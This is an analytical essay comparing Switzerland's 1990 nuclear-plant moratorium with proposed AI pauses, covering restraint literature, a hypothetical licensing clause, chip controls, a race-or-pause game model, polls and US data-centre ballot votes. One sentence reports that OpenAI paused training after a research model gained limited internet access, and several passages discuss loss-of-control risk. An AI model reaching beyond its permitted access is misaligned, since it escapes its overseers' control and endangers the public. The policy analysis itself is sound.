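The moratorium probably did not prevent any plant from being built. It probably strengthened the case for extending the life of old reactors, and it calmed the dispute over new ones for a few years. A moratorium is easier to reverse when nobody has a half-finished reactor or a workforce waiting for it to end, so the Swiss case gives little evidence of how a ban would fare against companies that were ready to build.

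Cost may matter more than the law in the present dispute as well. SRF's *Neue Atomkraftwerke erlaubt* puts the price of a new plant at about 13 billion francs. A study described in Baublatt's *Neues AKW kostet bis 43 Milliarden Franken* (2026) puts it at up to 43 billion, with no electricity before 2050. The business alliance campaigning for a yes in February, which includes BKW, says that lifting the ban does not mean anyone will build a plant. BKW's head of production told the press in October that new nuclear plants in Switzerland were "not realistic" under present conditions, and Nein zu neuen AKW now quotes the remark in its campaign for a no.

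## How far the Swiss case carries over to a pause on AI

People who argue for or against an AI pause do not seem to have used the Swiss vote as a precedent. They draw on other cases of technological restraint, in which people decided not to develop or deploy a technology they could have built.

### What the literature on restraint would make of the vote

*Paths Untaken* (Maas, 2022) has the widest collection of cases. It lists technologies that states or companies delayed or gave up although they looked inevitable at the time. Governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered, and a Soviet committee cancelled an early version of the internet. Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is because projects that nobody built are much less well known than the dangerous weapons that exist, and people who do hear of an unbuilt project tend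 to assume it was never viable.

Some of the evidence that the Swiss reactors would not have been built even without the moratorium dates from before the vote, since parliament paid to end the Kaiseraugst project 18 months earlier. Maas could still count the episode as restraint through domestic politics and law, which he wants people to consider alongside international treaties. However, he defines restraint as an indefinite decision, so the ten-year moratorium was strictly a delay, and the open-ended ban in force since 2018 is a better example.

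Maas is cautious about applying this history to AI. He finds that restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop and earned nothing in the meantime, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. A nuclear plant takes about ten years to build and earns nothing until it opens, whereas AI companies can sell each new model soon after training it. Public dislike of AI was weak when Maas wrote, but polls from 2026 suggest it has grown.

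AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* uses American nuclear power to argue that one country's rules can stop progress in a whole field. Regulation made new reactors uneconomic in the United States, and innovation did not simply move elsewhere. Countries that build reactors today still use designs from before 1970. The Swiss case adds little to this argument, because Switzerland bought its reactors from foreign builders and the moratorium did not ban nuclear research. Swiss voters stopped their country from deploying a technology that others had developed, whereas an AI pause would stop the development itself.

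*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They deal with the early control of atomic energy, rivalry between states, international institutions and domestic safety rules, but none of the cases it describes is a public vote. Hatz argues that the analogy can be useful even though the technologies differ, because it supplies concepts, helps people avoid approaches that failed, and makes radical proposals easier to discuss. The Swiss vote would help most with the last of these, because it shows that voters in a rich democracy have imposed a halt on a technology against their government's advice.

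American voters also endorsed a halt in the 1980s, when a campaign to freeze the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons won referendums in nine states. President Reagan, who had suggested that the Soviets were manipulating the campaign's supporters, later told them he was with them. Judging what such a campaign achieved requires comparing how likely the outcome was with and without it. By that standard, the Swiss vote probably achieved little, because a ten-year halt was already likely.

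### The 1990 clause as an AI rule

Rewriting the 1990 clause for AI makes the differences easier to see. The following version is only an illustration, and nobody has proposed it:

> For ten years from the acceptance of this provision, the federal government shall grant no licence to plan, train, test or release a new frontier AI system. A system is new if its training was not complete on 30 June 2026.

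| | 1990 clause | AI version |
|---|---|---|
| What needs a licence | Planning, building, commissioning and operating a reactor | Planning, training, testing and releasing any model that takes more than a set amount of computing power to train |
| What counts as new | A plant without a construction licence on the cut-off date | A model whose training was not complete on the cut-off date |
| Cut-off date | Nearly seven months before the filing | The same, for an initiative filed in late January 2027 |
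| What stays in use | The five operating plants | Models that were complete by the cut-off date |
| What remains legal | Research, power increases, imported electricity | Research on smaller models, improvements to old ones, foreign AI services |
| End | Automatic, after ten years | Automatic, after ten years |

The first problem is the cut-off date. If the vote took as long to arrive as it did in 1990, it would fall in June 2030. By then companies would have released four years' worth of models that counted as new. The government could not license these models, so their developers would have to withdraw them. The early cut-off did not have this effect in 1990 because nobody had started building a plant between the cut-off and the vote. In AI it would make the moratorium closer to a phase-out, which could lose the support of people like those who voted for the moratorium but against the phase-out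 in 1990. A cut-off on the day of the vote would avoid this, but it would give companies a reason to rush their training during the campaign.

Another difficulty is that AI companies could keep improving their old models during a pause. Swiss utilities responded to the moratorium by getting more power out of their existing reactors. AI companies could similarly train old models further, give them better tools or let them compute for longer on each task, and the gains might be larger than they were at the reactors. A stricter moratorium could ban such improvements, but Swiss voters rejected one of that kind in 2003.

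Advocates of an AI pause also tend to want it to end when a condition is met rather than on a set date. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, propose a worldwide halt until researchers have justified confidence that they can resume without risking a catastrophe. They think this could take decades. This resembles the alternative that Basler described to the Swiss parliament, a moratorium until inherently safe reactors existed. A condition suits the purpose better because nobody knows how long the safety research will take. But somebody has to judge whether the condition has been met, and voters cannot know how long a ban they are accepting.

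### Training that can move abroad

The Swiss ban was easy to enforce because a licence system already existed, there were few candidate sites, and a nuclear building site is impossible to hide. No comparable licence exists for training an AI model, so an AI moratorium would require creating one first. AI Impacts concedes that researchers can work on AI remotely and that anyone can copy a finished model, which makes AI harder to contain than most technologies.

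Supporters of a pause reply that training needs hardware, which is easy to find. Only one or a few companies in the world can do the most advanced work at several stages of the chip supply chain. *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (Krueger, 2026) proposes ending production of chips that can train AI and making "inference-only" chips instead, which could only run approved models and would be useless for training even if stolen or smuggled. Krueger, who founded a non-profit that warns about AI risks, says governments could locate and control more than 99.9 percent of existing chips.

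That figure comes from a paper he co-wrote, and much of the argument depends on it. Some of the work Hatz reviewed is less confident, because chips are not radioactive and so are harder to detect than uranium. Controlling chips is still the best answer to the worry about relocation, and it makes the comparison with reactors closer. But it also moves the decision away from most voters. A Swiss ban could have stopped a plant at Graben but could not stop a factory in Taiwan from making chips for a data centre in Texas.

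### A risk that one country cannot vote away

Many of the people who voted in 1990 lived near a reactor, and a ban on new plants kept more from being built nearby. It protected them only partly, because Chernobyl had shown that fallout crosses borders and France kept running its reactors. With advanced AI, the main fear is a loss of control that would harm everyone, wherever it began. A country that paused alone would give up the benefits and remain exposed to most of the risk. Critics add that it would fall behind its rivals. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, as saying that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

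*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to argue that a moratorium can nevertheless be in a state's own interest. It models two rival powers, a leader and a laggard, each of which either races towards superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually all economically relevant domains) or pauses. It sets the value of winning safely at 1 and assumes, based on expert surveys, that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The most important variable is C, the harm from losing control, which both states suffer no matter which one causes it.

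A much simpler calculation than theirs shows the idea. Suppose the rival has paused, and a state would gain nothing by pausing but would certainly win by racing, with a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. If victory is worth 1 and loss of control is worth −C, the expected value of racing is 0.85 − 0.15 × C, which is negative once C exceeds about 5.7. A state that considers loss of control six times as bad as victory is good should therefore pause out of self-interest alone.

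In the full model, the result also depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains over the loser, and how uncertain it is that anyone can build superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues find four possible situations:

- Both states do best to pause.
- Both race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe. This is most likely when they are almost level.
- Both would prefer a joint pause, but neither trusts the other to keep to it.
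- The leader pauses, and the laggard races to overtake it.

This argument refutes the claim that a pause is always against a state's interest. It does not show that a pause is in any state's interest now, and Roussel and colleagues admit that the room for one currently appears limited. The argument also applies only to countries that could plausibly win the race. Switzerland could not, so a Swiss halt would barely change the risk to Swiss voters, whereas a halt in the United States would change it much more.

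A public vote might help most where the obstacle is distrust. In the model, states act on how much harm they believe a loss of control would cause, and Roussel and colleagues treat opinion polls as evidence that this perceived harm is rising. A binding vote would be stronger evidence than a poll. A rival would also find it easier to believe a government whose constitution forbids it to race, although the rival might use the opportunity to catch up.

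### Ten years, and what to import in the meantime

Reactor designs changed little during the Swiss moratorium, so utilities could still buy much the same technology when it expired. AI changes faster; ChatGPT, for example, did not exist in 2016. A country that paused AI development for a decade could find that its researchers had left and that its laws dealt with systems nobody used any more.

A shorter pause is the obvious alternative, but a popular initiative is poorly suited to achieving one. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The Swiss moratorium initiative took almost seven times as long, three years and five months, just to get from filing to vote. AI Impacts expects that a longer pause would also slow research on better algorithms, as money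 and talent moved to other industries. Adolf Ogi warned of a similar effect on Swiss nuclear engineering, but in the case of AI it would help the pause work.

Swiss voters could refuse new reactors without expecting power shortages because Switzerland could import French electricity, which was as good as its own. A country that stopped training its own AI models could similarly go on using foreign ones. That would make a national pause easier to accept but also rather pointless, because the country's citizens would be paying foreign companies to continue the development they had voted against. The United States, however, could not import an equal substitute if it paused, because its own companies make the best models.

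Some advocates would therefore extend the ban beyond the countries that agree to it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would allow only member states to own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Members would also have to support, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to prevent its development in other states. This might close the gap, but it would require far more power over other countries than was claimed by Swiss voters, who did not try to stop France from building reactors.

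### Who decides on AI pauses in late 2026

So far, AI companies have decided for themselves whether to pause. OpenAI (2026) reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited internet access. In August, it had announced a two-week pause in some of its training. These pauses lasted days or weeks, and OpenAI itself decided when to resume.

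In the US Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three other proposals, none of them law, that would let the government block dangerous models. One would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which would create something like the licence that the Swiss clause relied on.

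Polls suggest that many Americans would go further. In a September poll, 68 percent of US voters backed the Sanders/Casar bill for an AI pause (Common Dreams, 2026). *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes another survey, in which more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. According to Krueger, most Americans, including 70 percent of Democrats, want American companies to pause until Congress acts, even if foreign rivals don't. If so, voters worry less than many experts about falling behind China.

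These figures are a weak guide to how a vote would turn out. Even the Swiss survey, which only asked people to remember how they had voted, overstated support for the moratorium. People who answer a poll on an AI pause have not been through a campaign in which companies warn them about jobs and national security. Campaigners could also use AI. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (Altman 2026) describes how political groups already use it to draft ballot initiatives, gather signatures and persuade voters.

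The United States has no national referendums, but it held local votes on a closely related issue in November 2026. Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, the buildings that house AI chips, and went against the industry in 40. The measures included bans, limits on electricity use and rules requiring voter approval for new projects (Redbud Consulting, *Data Centers on the Ballot*, 2026). Some were moratoriums on development (Williams, *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures*, 2026).

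These votes resemble the Swiss one more than any vote on an AI pause would, since they concern large, visible installations that need local permission. Krueger takes them as a sign that Americans want to pause AI itself, but the reported motives only partly support him. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) attributes the results to anger about utility costs and pollution. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) also mentions local control and the rapid expansion of AI infrastructure. People can object to a data centre in their town and still use AI that runs in a data centre elsewhere. But local opposition can grow into a wider movement, as it did after Kaiseraugst.

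Switzerland could hold a national vote on an AI pause, but there is little sign of demand for one. In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent four days discussing AI at a citizens' assembly. The EPFL AI Center's *Assemblée citoyenne sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) lists their 20 proposals, which include a federal AI office, permanent funding for AI research and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. None of the proposals is for a pause, although the participants chose the topics themselves and thought AI was perhaps developing too fast for politics to keep up. On average, they said they viewed AI more favourably at the end than at the start.

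An AI research centre hosted the assembly, and one of its professors gave the opening lecture. This may have had some influence, though participants rated the organisers as highly neutral. In a survey before the assembly, 70 percent of 734 respondents wanted the authorities to regulate AI development strictly, and 63 percent were very or extremely worried that AI would become too powerful or uncontrollable. Only about a tenth of the people who received the questionnaire answered it.

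A popular initiative on AI is already under way. The Swiss Federal Chancellery (2026) published its text in March. The initiative would oblige online platforms, search engines and providers of AI-generated content to protect people's fundamental rights.
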